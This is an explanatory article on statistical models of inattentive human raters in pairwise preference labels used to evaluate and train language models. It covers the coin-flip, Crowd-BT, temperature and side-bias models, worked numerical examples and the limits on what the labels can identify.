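# Modelling Rater Attentiveness in Human Pairwise Preference Labels

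## What a careless rater does to a preference label

A preference label is one rater's choice of the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, collect millions of these labels because no formula can score the replies to much of what people ask. Some raters click without reading. Statistical models of rater attentiveness represent this carelessness as a hidden quantity for each rater. They are used to estimate what careful raters would have chosen, based on the labels and usually some outside information.

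Large developers employ full-time annotators to label preferences, researchers hire crowd workers by the task on platforms such as Prolific, and chat services ask their own users. ChatGPT, for example, occasionally shows two responses to one query, and the user clicks the preferred one. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) observe that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions but have no incentive to choose carefully, and that a platform cannot insert test questions into their conversations. Hired annotators also produce bad labels, and *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) names exhaustion and lack of expertise as common causes. It also predicts random, effort-saving answers wherever nobody checks the work.

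Developers use the labels both to evaluate models and to train them. In evaluation, the share of labels that favour system A over system B measures which is better. In training, the labels usually go into a reward model, a second model that learns to score answers, and its scores are then used to train the language model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the labels. One company may do all of this. Cohere's *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a language model for businesses, gives head-to-head win rates from specially trained annotators who judged the answers blind, and it also describes a reward model and several preference-training methods, including DPO.

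### Why there is no answer key

As Liu and colleagues point out, raters may legitimately disagree about which of two answers is better, so a single label that goes against the majority does not prove that the rater was careless. Carelessness is easier to detect in image labelling, where an evaluator can check nearly every label against a correct answer, such as whether a photograph contains a cat.

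An evaluator can hope to estimate a pair's true preference rate, p, which is the proportion of the rater population that would choose A's answer if everyone read both. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) defines it more exactly as the average, over the population, of each annotator's probability of preferring A's answer. If everyone's view is fixed, each of these probabilities is 0 or 1, and p is the fraction of people who prefer A's answer. When p = 0.8, one attentive reader in five prefers B's answer without making a mistake.

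Disagreement is therefore a poor sign of carelessness. Two randomly chosen attentive raters judging a pair with p = 0.8 agree only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). In *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for video generation models, seven annotators cast 2,696 votes on pairs of videos, with a mean agreement of 66.9%, which the paper attributes to the task's subjectivity. That explanation is plausible, but seven people with identical taste could produce the same figure if they looked properly at 58% of the pairs and guessed at the rest.

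### The coin-flip model

A rater who chooses at random still records A or B, so a careless label looks like any other. The analyst therefore has to model carelessness as a latent variable, an unobserved quantity inferred from its effect on the data.

Liu and colleagues start with a hidden switch, V, for every label. When V = 1 the rater judges the pair and chooses A with probability p. When V = 0 the rater picks either answer with probability 1/2. The chance that V = 1 is the rater's attentiveness, η (the Greek letter eta), a number from 0 to 1. In the simplest version η is the same for every pair the rater sees. A label can come out as A in two ways, and adding them gives the whole model:

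P(label = A) = η × p + (1 − η) × 1/2

P(label = A) = 1/2 + η(p − 1/2)

The second line rearranges the first into the form that Cai and Li use. A rater with η = 1 chooses A with probability p, and a rater with η = 0 chooses A with probability 0.5. If p = 0.8, someone who reads half the time (η = 0.5) chooses A with probability 0.65.

Real evaluations involve many pairs, each with its own p. Write μ for the average of p over the pairs, which is the share of choices that would go to A if every rater were attentive. As long as η does not vary from pair to pair, averaging the formula over pairs leaves its shape alone:

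P(label = A) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

Cai and Li prove this as their first lemma. An analyst can therefore study attention using only each rater's tally of A and B choices, without the text of the prompts or answers.

### One hundred raters

Suppose 100 raters each judge 20 pairs of answers from systems A and B. Seventy of them are attentive and choose A 80% of the time. The other 30 toss a coin for every pair.

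| Raters | Labels | Expected choices of A | Rate for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 attentive (η = 1) | 1,400 | 1,120 | 80% |
| 30 tossing coins (η = 0) | 600 | 300 | 50% |
| All 100 | 2,000 | 1,420 | 71% |

The raw win rate (the share of collected labels that favour A) is 71%, while the true preference rate is 80%. The formula gives the same raw win rate when η is replaced by the raters' average attentiveness of 0.7: 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.71.

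The nine missing points are a net figure, because errors in the two directions partly cancel. If the 30 careless raters had read their pairs and shared the other raters' tastes, they would have chosen A 480 times and B 120 times. Flipping a coin instead changes about half of each. Some 240 choices move from A to B and 60 move from B to A, which leaves A 180 labels short, or 9% of 2,000. So 300 labels, 15% of the total, differ from what attentive rating would have produced, and nobody can identify them by inspecting labels individually.

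Collecting more labels from the same mix of raters does not remove the bias. *Judging with Confidence* proves that the average of m labels is an unbiased estimate of p, with variance p(1 − p)/m, when each label is a draw from a randomly chosen annotator's own preferences. Coin tossers violate that condition because their labels do not reflect their preferences. In the example, the raw rate has a standard error of about one percentage point. With 200,000 labels, the standard error would fall to a tenth of a point, but the raw rate would still be 71%.

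### The pull towards 50%

Carelessness of this kind multiplies the distance between a preference rate and 50% by the raters' average attentiveness. At an average of 0.7, a true rate of 95% appears as 81.5%, and one of 55% appears as 53.5%. Lopsided comparisons lose the most points. Close comparisons become harder to settle because a 5-point lead shrinks to 3.5 points while the chance variation stays about the same. The evaluator therefore needs roughly twice as many labels (1/0.7² ≈ 2.04) to tell the lead from a tie.

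Raters who choose at random pull the expected raw rate toward 50% but not past it. If attentive raters favour A on average, A's expected raw rate therefore stays above 50% as long as anyone is paying attention. B can still come out ahead in a sample by chance, and this becomes more likely as A's expected lead shrinks.

The result depends on attention being unrelated to both the pair and the rater's own tastes. Cai and Li suggest that users may read long, detailed responses less carefully. Suppose half of the pairs have long answers, and attentive raters choose A on 90% of them, but raters read only one in five and choose at random on the rest. The other half have short answers, which everybody reads, and A wins 30%. A's true rate is then 60%, but its raw rate is 58% on the long pairs and 30% on the short ones, or 44% overall, so the raw labels rank the two systems in the wrong order.

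When the condition holds, an evaluator who knows that average attentiveness is 0.7 can divide the observed 21-point lead by 0.7 to recover the attentive raters' 30-point lead. The evaluator can't infer attentiveness from the raw rate alone, because 100 fully attentive raters with a true preference rate of 71% would produce the same rate.

### More than two systems

Leaderboards rank many systems at once, and there a plain win rate can mislead, because it depends on how strong the opponents were. The usual remedy is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each system i a score sᵢ and sets

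P(i beats j) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

The win probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The scores also predict results for pairs that nobody has compared. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, A has a predicted 94% chance of beating C. Many papers write λ for exp(s), which turns the formula into λᵢ / (λᵢ + λⱼ). Reward models commonly use the same equation, with a score for each answer instead of each system.

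The standard model treats every comparison as equally reliable. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025) object in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* that participants in human evaluations "may rush, guess, or lose focus", and that ignoring this distorts the scores. In the running example, attentive raters alone would put A ahead of B by 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 80/20), but fitting the standard model to all 2,000 labels gives 0.90 (the logarithm of 71/29).

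Aczel and colleagues replace p in the coin-flip model with the Bradley–Terry probability:

P(rater chooses i over j) = η × exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ)) + (1 − η) × 1/2

Under the standard model, a vastly better system wins almost every comparison, but a rater with η = 0.7 chooses it at most 85% of the time, however large the gap in scores, because 30% of the rater's clicks are random and half of those go to the worse answer. Carelessness can take other forms. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) considers both the coin flip and a temperature model, in which a less reliable rater responds more weakly to every difference in quality.

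### Where the model comes from

Methods for estimating a rater's reliability without an answer key long predate language models. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates from error-prone patient records, even when the patient's true response is not available. They used expectation–maximisation (EM), which alternates between inferring the true responses from the current error rates and re-estimating the error rates from those inferred responses.

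Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, built on that model and formally defined the careless rater. Their "spammer" assigns labels at random, and may be a person who does not understand the criteria or does not look, or a bot. An annotator's score is the probability of saying yes when the truth is yes, plus the probability of saying no when the truth is no, minus one. A spammer scores zero. A rater who reads with probability η, is always right after reading, and otherwise tosses a fair coin is correct with probability (1 + η)/2 in both cases, and so scores η. Both of these older models assume a true label behind the noise. The coin-flip model for preferences keeps the hidden reliability but replaces the true label with the population share p.

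Researchers in psychophysics, the experimental study of perception, arrived at the same mixture in a different way. Observers asked which of two intervals contained a signal sometimes miss one that anyone could detect, which researchers call a lapse. On a lapse trial the observer is right half the time, so lapses compress the whole performance curve in proportion, as *Four Theorems on the Psychometric Function* explains. *Psychophysical measurements in children* gives the example of an observer who lapses on 5% of trials and whose performance levels off at 97.5% correct.

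*The psychometric function I*, by Wichmann and Hill, shows how much a single lapse can distort an analysis that doesn't account for lapses. In their example, a hypothetical observer completes six blocks of about 50 trials, blinks on the last trial, and guesses wrong. Performance in that block drops from 100% to 98%, and the estimated slope of the curve falls from 1.045 to 0.560. When the fit includes a lapse parameter, the slope is 1.062. Wichmann and Hill cap that parameter at 0.06 and say that an observer who exceeds it needs encouragement or possibly replacement. For someone who guesses between two options, 0.06 corresponds to η = 0.88, well above the average of 0.7 in the running example.

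Lapses may not reflect inattention. Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues (2021), in *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, trained rats to judge whether a train of clicks and flashes was fast or slow. The flashes matched the rate of the clicks on some trials and were uninformative on others. A rat could not tell the two kinds of trial apart without attending, so inattention should have produced equal lapse rates. The rats lapsed more often when the flashes were uninformative, and a model in which they were trying out an uncertain option fitted the data better. Paid annotators differ from rats, but the same caution applies to them, because η measures how random a rater's choices look, and calling it attentiveness is an interpretation.

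The application to language-model feedback dates from 2025, and much of it comes from one group of researchers around Xiaocheng Li at Imperial College London. *How Humans Help LLMs*, by Liu and colleagues, appeared in February and dealt with hired annotators. The golden-questions paper followed in May with experiments on Prolific, and in October Cai and Li extended the model to chat users. Cai and Li simulated these users, using a reward model for the attentive responses and a programmed coin toss for the careless ones. Their experiments can test whether the fitting method works when the coin-flip model is true, but they provide no evidence that real users behave that way.

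## Choosing how carelessness enters the model

In the coin-flip model, a rater either judges a pair or ignores it. Some real raters instead skim every answer, misread the instructions, always click on the left, or give up when the answers get long. Each behaviour implies a different formula for the probability of a label, and the analyst has to choose one before estimating anything.

Most of the candidates build on the Bradley–Terry model, in which an attentive rater chooses i over j with probability σ(d), where d is the score difference sᵢ − sⱼ and σ is the logistic function, σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)).

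### Random clicks and honest slips

The model that Aczel and colleagues call BBQ is the coin flip in this notation:

P(i over j) = η σ(d) + (1 − η) × 1/2

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, started from mistakes instead of inattention. In their model, Crowd-BT, every label begins as a true preference that follows the Bradley–Terry probability. The rater reports it with probability a (for agreement) and reports the opposite the rest of the time:

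P(i over j) = a σ(d) + (1 − a) σ(−d)

The paper uses η for a, so a published η of 0.5 means a rater who chooses at random, not one who reads half the pairs.

The two formulas look different but are the same. Because σ(−d) = 1 − σ(d), they rearrange to

Crowd-BT: P = (1 − a) + (2a − 1) σ(d)

BBQ: P = (1 − η)/2 + η σ(d)

and these lines coincide when η = 2a − 1. A rater who reverses 20% of their judgements has a = 0.8 and therefore η = 0.6. In the coin-flip account the same rater clicks at random on 40% of the pairs, and half of those clicks happen to land on the answer that the rater would have chosen anyway. Both accounts give the same probability for every pair, so no number of labels can separate an honest slip from a random click. The 30 coin tossers in the running example could be diligent readers who press the wrong button half of the time.

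The accounts do differ on individual labels. Suppose this rater chooses A on a pair with p = 0.8. In the coin-flip account, the chance that the rater judged the pair is 0.48/0.68, or 71%. In the flipping account, the chance that the label reports the true preference is 0.64/0.68, or 94%. A platform that deletes individual "unread" labels, or docks pay for them, is therefore relying on the account it picked rather than on anything in the data.

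Flipping models also differ in what the rater flips. Crowd-BT allows two careful raters to disagree, because it draws a new preference for each label. *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2018) instead assumes that all annotators share one true order for each pair, and estimates each annotator's "probability of flipping" it. That assumption is reasonable for one of the paper's tests, which ranks images of handwritten digits by the value of the digit. With preference labels, it counts a minority preference as an error. If A is taken as the true winner of every pair in the running example, the 70 attentive raters each get a flip rate of about 20%, or η = 0.6, because they sometimes prefer B, even though they read everything.

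### Raters who see less clearly

Carelessness can also blur a judgement without replacing it. Someone who skims two answers will notice that one is gibberish but may miss that one is slightly more accurate. The temperature model multiplies the score difference by a sensitivity, β:

P(i over j) = σ(βd)

In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) let β range from −1 to 1. An ideal annotator has β = 1, a random one has β = 0, and one who tends to choose the worse item has a negative β. The formula comes from physics, where β is the inverse of temperature and a higher temperature means more randomness.

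We can think of a rater as perceiving the quality of each answer with some random noise and picking whichever seems better. More noise has the same effect as a smaller β. *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (2019) builds on this idea, which goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, and gives each user a personal noise level.

For close pairs, the temperature and coin-flip models are almost impossible to tell apart. When d is small, σ(d) is roughly 1/2 + d/4, so the coin-flip probability is about 1/2 + ηd/4 and the temperature probability is about 1/2 + βd/4. A rater with η = 0.6 therefore behaves like one with β = 0.6 until d gets larger.

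| Score difference | Attentive rater | Coin flip, η = 0.6 | Temperature, β = 0.6 | Labels needed to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 65% | about 19,000 |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 77% | about 490 |
| 3 | 95% | 77% | 86% | about 94 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 80% | 97% | about 21 |

The last column gives the number of labels needed for the difference between the two predictions to equal two standard errors, if the analyst already knows the scores. An analyst who has to estimate the scores from the same labels needs more labels.

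The coin-flip model caps the probability that a rater picks the better answer at (1 + η)/2, which is 80% for this rater. The temperature model has no cap below 100%, so pairs in which one answer is much better can show which model fits. A comparison of two similar chatbots may contain few such pairs. At the running example's difference of 1.39, the coin-flip model predicts 68% and the temperature model predicts 70%. An evaluator can test which model holds by adding some pairs in which one answer is plainly bad.

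Choosing the wrong form has a cost. Take a rater who clicks at random on 10% of pairs and judges the rest properly. At a score difference of 6 this person picks the better answer 95% of the time, which the temperature model can reproduce only with β ≈ 0.48. On close pairs the same person looks like β = 0.9. A single β has to compromise between the two, or else the fitted gap between the answers comes out too small. Wichmann and Hill's blinking observer caused the same trouble, and their remedy carries over. Their curve has a slope and a lapse rate, which in the present notation gives

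P(i over j) = η σ(βd) + (1 − η) × 1/2

Including both η and β means estimating two parameters per rater. Someone who labels 20 pairs is unlikely to see enough easy pairs (for η) and enough close ones (for β) to estimate both precisely.

The two forms also require different corrections to a raw win rate. Under the coin-flip model, dividing A's lead by average attentiveness works for any mix of pairs. Under the temperature model, the right factor depends on the mix. Suppose A's true rate is 80% and all raters have β = 0.6. If A's true rate is 80% on every pair, the raw rate is 70%. If half of the pairs are near-certain wins for A and its true rate on the other half is 60%, the overall true rate is still 80%, but the raw rate is 77%. An analyst who adopts the temperature model therefore needs to know how the gaps between responses vary across pairs before correcting the raw rate.

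There is some direct evidence that people differ in sensitivity. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, reanalysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two rotated bars lay closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true gap was known on each trial. The slope of the choice curve ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across participants, a factor of six. Lapses such as stray clicks would also flatten a plain logistic curve, so they may explain some of the spread. Xing also notes that the slope combines attention, effort and eyesight, and judging bars is a very different task from judging essays.

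### Raters with a habit

A rater who never reads may still be predictable. Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, replaced the coin with a habit. In their model, FactorBT, a rater either judges the pair or responds to some irrelevant feature of it, such as the side of the screen:

P(i over j) = η σ(d) + (1 − η) σ(rx)

For screen position, x is 1 when item i is on the left and −1 when it is on the right, and r measures how strongly the rater reacts to position. A large positive r describes someone who clicks left whenever they aren't reading. When r = 0, σ(rx) is 1/2, which gives the coin flip again. With several features, rx becomes a sum. The paper writes the first weight as σ(γ).

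If the 30 careless raters in the running example always click left, their effect on the raw rate depends on where A appears. If the evaluator randomises the sides, they still choose A half the time and the raw rate stays at 71%. If A is always on the left, they choose it every time and the raw rate rises to 86%, above the true rate of 80%. If A is always on the right, they never choose it and the raw rate falls to 56%. The rule that carelessness pulls results towards 50% but never past it holds only when careless clicks split evenly between the two systems.

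Randomising the sides stops side bias from favouring either answer on average, but a model without a side term still loses information. As Bugakova and colleagues point out, Crowd-BT gives a side-biased worker an agreement rate near 0.5 and so gets no information from that worker's labels. If p = 0.8, a rater who reads 60% of pairs and clicks left on the rest will choose A 88% of the time when it is on the left and 48% of the time when it is on the right. The average is 68%, the same as for a rater with η = 0.6 who tosses a coin when not reading. But because the side-biased rater clicks right only after reading, an analyst who knows the habit gets about 47% more information about p from each label, and needs about a third fewer labels for the same precision.

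The bias can also be added as a term inside the logistic function. Shejole and colleagues describe a model called BARP that does this for an evaluator's bias for or against a group of items, and applying the same idea to screen position gives σ(d + cx). When the two answers are equally good, a rater with c = 1 picks the left-hand one 73% of the time, close to the 70% for the FactorBT rater in the last paragraph. When the right-hand answer is better by 3, the rater with c = 1 still picks the left-hand one 12% of the time, compared with 43% for the FactorBT rater. The added term suits a rater who leans slightly towards whichever answer comes first, while FactorBT suits one who often doesn't read the answers at all.

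Both versions require the analyst to specify in advance which features should not count. Excluding screen position is uncontroversial, but excluding length is debatable because a reader may reasonably prefer the shorter answer. A model that treats length as irrelevant will remove that preference along with the bias.

### Raters who choose the wrong answer

Chen and colleagues also wanted to handle annotators who give the wrong label most of the time, whether from malice or because they misunderstood the criteria. Someone who thinks the task is to mark the worse answer has an agreement rate near 0, which the conversion turns into an η near −1. Crowd-BT then counts each of this person's labels as a good label for the other item. The temperature model does the same with β = −1. Chen and colleagues object that a model that expresses reliability only as a noise variance cannot do this, because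 a variance is never negative.

BBQ keeps η between 0 and 1, so it can disregard a reversed rater's labels but can't use the information in them. Suppose that 10 of the 30 careless raters in the running example have the instructions backwards and the other 20 answer at random. The raw rate falls to 68%, an 18-point lead over chance. If the reversed raters count as −1, average attentiveness is 0.6, and dividing 18 by 0.6 recovers the true lead of 30 points, or a rate of 80%. If they count as 0, the average is 0.7 and the corrected rate is only 76%.

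Genuine reversal is hard to identify, though. Aczel and colleagues found several unscreened raters of compressed images who agreed with the final ranking less than half of the time, and describe them as systematically disagreeing with the majority. But their crowd raters made fewer than 40 comparisons each, and a rater who guesses at random on 40 comparisons has a 44% chance of agreeing less than half of the time. A rater who sincerely prefers terse answers when most people prefer thorough ones will also score below half, and a model that allows negative η will count that rater's votes for the side they voted against.

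### Attention that depends on the pair

All of these models give a rater one level of attention for the whole job. That fails when raters skip long answers, as in the earlier example. Xing attaches attention to the pair instead:

P(i over j) = σ(b + βΔ)

Here Δ is the difference in value that the rater would find after considering everything relevant. The nonnegative multiplier β is the attention the rater gives the pair, and b (η in the paper) is a default, such as a leaning towards the first or the more confident answer. The formula has the same form as the temperature model, but b and β can change with every pair.

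The idea comes from the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people decide how much to find out before they choose. A rater benefits from choosing well but must spend effort on each unit of information. Under the best policy, the log odds of a choice rise with the difference in payoff divided by the effort per unit of information, so β is high where checking is easy and low where it is hard. Xing says that the theory motivates the formula but does not fully derive it, because the result applies once the facts of a comparison are settled and does not by itself give the overall probability of a label.

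The model separates two reasons for a near-even split. With no default, raters choose the better answer 55% of the time when Δ = 0.2 and β = 1, and also when Δ = 2 and β = 0.1. In the first case, the answers are almost equally good. In the second, one answer is much better, but the other's flaw is hard to find, perhaps a false claim in fluent prose or a bug deep in some code. Xing calls these cases "hard because close" and "hard because hidden". The Bradley–Terry model treats both as small gaps in quality, so a reward model trained on such labels would learn that the false claim hardly matters.

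The information a label carries about Δ scales with the square of β, so at a tenth of the attention, learning which answer is better takes about a hundred times as many labels. Other measurements, such as response time, may help separate the two cases. In the experiment with rotated bars, responses took an average of 2.2 seconds on ties and 1.4 seconds at the largest gap.

Uneven attention can also put systems in the wrong order even when most raters prefer the better one in every pair. Xing gives an example with three items, A, B and C, worth 2, 1 and 0. Raters pay much more attention when comparing B with C than when comparing the other pairs. At one setting, A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time. A Bradley–Terry fit with equal numbers of comparisons gives B a score of 1.11, A a score of 0.98 and C a score of 0. B's large win over C raises its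 score by more than its narrow loss to A lowers it.

In that example the log odds are not additive. If one score per item fully explained the preferences, the log odds of A over C would equal those of A over B plus those of B over C. Xing looked for violations in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors choose between two anonymous chatbots. In 15,001 decisive votes on 32 models, no set of scores could explain 4.2% of the variation in log odds, compared with the 2.5% expected from sampling noise (p = 0.008). Counting ties as half wins weakened the result to p = 0.06. Xing warns that pooling votes across prompts and people could also produce the pattern.

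Coin tossing at a constant rate could also make votes depart from a plain Bradley–Terry model. In the earlier Bradley–Terry example, the true rates are 80% for A over B, 80% for B over C and 94% for A over C, and the first two log odds sum to the third. With η = 0.7 on every pair, the rates become 71%, 71% and 81%, so the first two log odds sum to 1.79 while the third is only 1.44. A constant level of attention just rescales the scores in the temperature model, but it breaks the addition rule in the coin-flip model. The Arena votes are evidence against a plain Bradley–Terry model, but they don't show that attention varied from pair to pair.

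A separate b and β for every pair would make the model too flexible to use, because Xing proves that any set of scores could then fit any comparison rates exactly. The usual solution is to let attention depend on a few recorded properties of the pair. Gupta and Narayanan sorted pairs into clusters by the differences between the two items' features and gave each annotator a separate flip rate in each cluster. On wine ratings with artificial noise that was the same for every pair, the extra rates made almost no difference (98.0% of orders correct, against 97.9%). On digit images labelled by five deliberately weak classifiers, whose errors depended on the pair, accuracy rose from 78.1% to 79.7%. That gain is statistically reliable but small, and it comes from machine rather than human annotators.

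Separate rates also require many labels. Twenty labels split over four clusters leave five in each, and with p = 0.8 an estimate of η from five labels has a standard error of about 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1. Giving each rater one overall level and having all raters share a single effect of length requires fewer labels. This would be enough in the long-answers example. If the analyst knows that η is 0.2 on long pairs and 1 on short ones, correcting the raw rates of 58% and 30% gives 90% and 30%, which recovers A's true rate of 60%.

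An earlier model from a different task sits between these approaches. Luo, Card and Jurafsky (2020), in *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming*, asked crowd workers whether sentences agreed with, disagreed with or were neutral towards the view that climate change is a serious concern. Each worker has a "vigilance", v, for how far they pay attention to the sentence. The weight of label k for a sentence is

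v × (how well k fits the sentence) + (1 − v) × (the worker's own bias towards k)

and a softmax function turns the three weights into probabilities. With only two labels, the log odds would be v times the difference in fit plus (1 − v) times the difference in bias. That is Xing's formula with β = v and b = (1 − v) × bias, except that v belongs to the worker and stays the same for every sentence. A worker without any bias follows the temperature model.

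Luo and colleagues contrast this with MACE, an older method in which annotators sometimes label at random and otherwise identify the true label. They assume instead that annotators' biases always affect their labels, but to differing degrees. The two methods gave the same final label to about 97% of the sentences, so the choice of form may matter little when the goal is only to find the most likely label for each item. It matters more when the goal is to estimate a preference rate, because both forms can identify A as better but differ by 17 points on how often A should win.

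### Matching the form to the collection setting

For crowd workers who each label a few dozen pairs with the sides randomised, the coin-flip form with η between 0 and 1 is a sensible default. One parameter per rater is about as much as 20 labels can support, and the correction to the average does not depend on how the gaps are spread. The evaluator should still record which answer was on which side, so that they can easily add the FactorBT term later. That term is essential if the layout was fixed.

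Specialists who check code or medical advice probably look at every pair, and they differ more in what they can notice, so the temperature model suits them better. If they work long shifts and sometimes click through without reading, the combined form with both η and β is worth trying, because full-time annotators can produce enough labels to fit it.

Chat users are harder to model. Most of them give too few labels to estimate a personal parameter of any kind, so the analyst has to pool their labels. Cai and Li worry that these users skim long responses, which suggests letting η depend on response length. Tasks where flaws are hard to find also need caution, whoever the raters are, because a split near 50% may mean only that nobody found the flaw.

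Negative values of η or β are best allowed only for questions that have a more or less right answer, such as which of two summaries contains a factual error. A rater who gets nearly all of these wrong has probably misread the instructions. On questions of taste, a rater who nearly always disagrees with the others may be giving an honest opinion, and a lower limit of zero at least prevents the model from reversing it.

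## What the labels alone can and cannot reveal

Even with a formula for carelessness, the labels may not be enough to determine its parameters. Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if different values of it always predict different data. If two explanations predict exactly the same data, even an unlimited number of labels can't show which is right.

In the coin-flip model for two systems, a rater chooses A with probability 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2). The labels therefore depend on η and μ only through the product η(μ − 1/2). In Cai and Li's example, a user chooses A 60% of the time. This user may be fully attentive (η = 1) with μ = 0.6, or may judge only one pair in five (η = 0.2) with μ = 1, because the product is 0.1 in both cases.

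The running example has the same ambiguity. Each row below predicts exactly the same rates for its two groups, 80% and 50%.

| True preference rate (μ) | η of the 70 | η of the 30 | Average η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.75 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 100% | 0.6 | 0 | 0.42 |

In the last row everyone who reads a pair prefers A, and the better raters read only 60% of their pairs.

Because η cannot exceed 1, the labels do set a lower limit on μ, which is the rate at which the most attentive group picks A. The raw win rate alone places μ between 71% and 100%, and knowing the two groups' rates narrows this to between 80% and 100%. A single rater's tally is too noisy to raise the limit further. If 70 attentive raters each pick A 80% of the time, the chance that at least one of them picks it all 20 times is about 56%. Allowing negative η removes the limit, because a true rate of 20%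 fits equally well if the 70 raters always report the opposite of what they prefer.

Relative attentiveness is easier to recover. Suppose all raters share the same μ, and one chooses A 65% of the time while another chooses it 80% of the time. Their distances from 50% are 15 and 30 points, so the first is half as attentive as the second, whatever μ is. Cai and Li tested this by trying to identify the more attentive half of a group of simulated users. They gave one version of their method the true μ and another only a rough prior centred on 0.8, and the two were about equally accurate at each of the four values of μ they tried. An evaluator needs the absolute level of attentiveness to correct a win rate, but a platform may not need it if it only wants to drop its least attentive users.

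### What the spread between raters adds

If every rater chose A with the same 71% probability, the number of A choices per rater out of 20 would still vary by chance. The variance would be 20 × 0.71 × 0.29, or about 4.1, assuming that each rater sees a random draw of pairs. In the running example, the variance is about 11.3. Chance within the two groups contributes 3.7, and the difference between their average counts (16 and 10) contributes 7.6. With 100 identical raters, the measured variance would have a standard error of about 0.6, so chance would be very unlikely to produce 11.3. The analyst can therefore reject the idea that all 100 raters are fully attentive and share a 71% preference for A.

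For raters who each give n labels, the variance beyond the 4.1 has a simple form:

excess variance = n(n − 1) × Var(η) × (μ − 1/2)²

Here Var(η) is the variance of attentiveness across raters. The excess of 7.2 implies that the raters' own rates have a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. But the formula multiplies Var(η) by (μ − 1/2)², which is unknown, so the same excess implies a standard deviation in η of 0.46 if μ is 80% and 0.27 if μ is 100%. The spread therefore shows that raters differ, but not how attentive any of them is.

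When n = 1 the excess is zero, so a chat service that gets one label from each user, or deletes the user identifiers, has no information about the spread. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) similarly proves that anonymous labels on a single pair reveal the average preference but not the reason for disagreement. An even split could come from people who each waver between the answers, from two groups with firm and opposite views, or from people who would all have chosen a tie if the interface had allowed it. The paper assumes that people forced to break a tie choose at random. Careless raters in the coin-flip model also choose at random, so an even split could also come from people who didn't read anything.

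Asking the same rater twice distinguishes some of these cases. Saravanan and colleagues show that the rate at which different raters disagree exceeds the rate at which raters disagree with themselves by half the variance of the raters' average responses (with A coded as +1 and B as −1). If half the raters always choose A and half always choose B, different raters disagree half the time and nobody disagrees with themselves. If everyone wavers or guesses, both rates are 50%.

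Recovering the mix of raters takes more than two labels per rater. An analyst who assumes two groups has three unknowns, each group's rate and the share of raters in the first group, but two labels per rater give only two independent equations, as *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) points out. With two labels per rater, the running example cannot be distinguished from a population in which half the raters choose A 85% of the time and the other half 57% of the time. Vandermeulen and Scott (2015), in *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples*, prove that 2m − 1 labels per rater are always enough to identify m groups and that 2m − 2 sometimes are not, so two groups need three labels per rater.

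Three labels per rater are enough in theory, but the two populations above are still hard to separate. The chance that a rater picks A all three times is 39.6% in one and 39.8% in the other. Even using every possible count of A choices, the analyst would need about 8,000 raters for the difference to reach two standard errors. The populations are considerably easier to separate with the 20 labels per rater in the running example.

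If the analyst doesn't assume a small number of groups, n labels per rater reveal only the first n moments of the distribution of rates (the averages of the rate, its square, its cube and so on). *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint* (2021) notes that researchers usually deal with this by assuming either a finite number of groups or a smooth curve such as the beta distribution. More labels per rater reduce the need for such assumptions, but even knowing every rater's rate exactly would not show how to split it into η and μ.

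Comparing raters' attentiveness also fails if μ differs between them, whether because their tastes differ or because they ask about different subjects. Cai and Li show that the model is not identifiable if each user has a separate, unrestricted μ. A user at 65% may be half as attentive as one at 80%, or may ask questions on which A's advantage is smaller. They suggest grouping users by subject, for example doctoral students in mathematics, chemistry and biology, and giving each group its own μ. In a simulation with 5,000 users in two known groups, their method moved its estimates from a starting value of 0.51 towards the true values of 0.6 and 0.9. The method also assumed a form for the distribution of η, and the simulated users within each group did share one μ.

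### Why close comparisons hide attention

If μ = 50%, the product η(μ − 1/2) is zero for every rater. A careful reader and a coin tosser both choose A half the time, so their tallies contain no information about attention. This happens when both answers come from the same model and neither position has an advantage, which is a common way to collect training data.

Cai and Li trained a language model on labels from simulated users, with and without first removing the users who seemed least attentive. When two different models had written the answers and μ was 0.74, removing those users raised the trained model's win rate against its starting version from 60% to 64%. When one model had written both answers and μ was 0.5, the win rate was 59% either way. Removing users according to their true attentiveness, which is known only in a simulation, gave a win rate of 67% in both cases. The data therefore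 contained plenty of careful users, but the method could not identify them when μ was 0.5.

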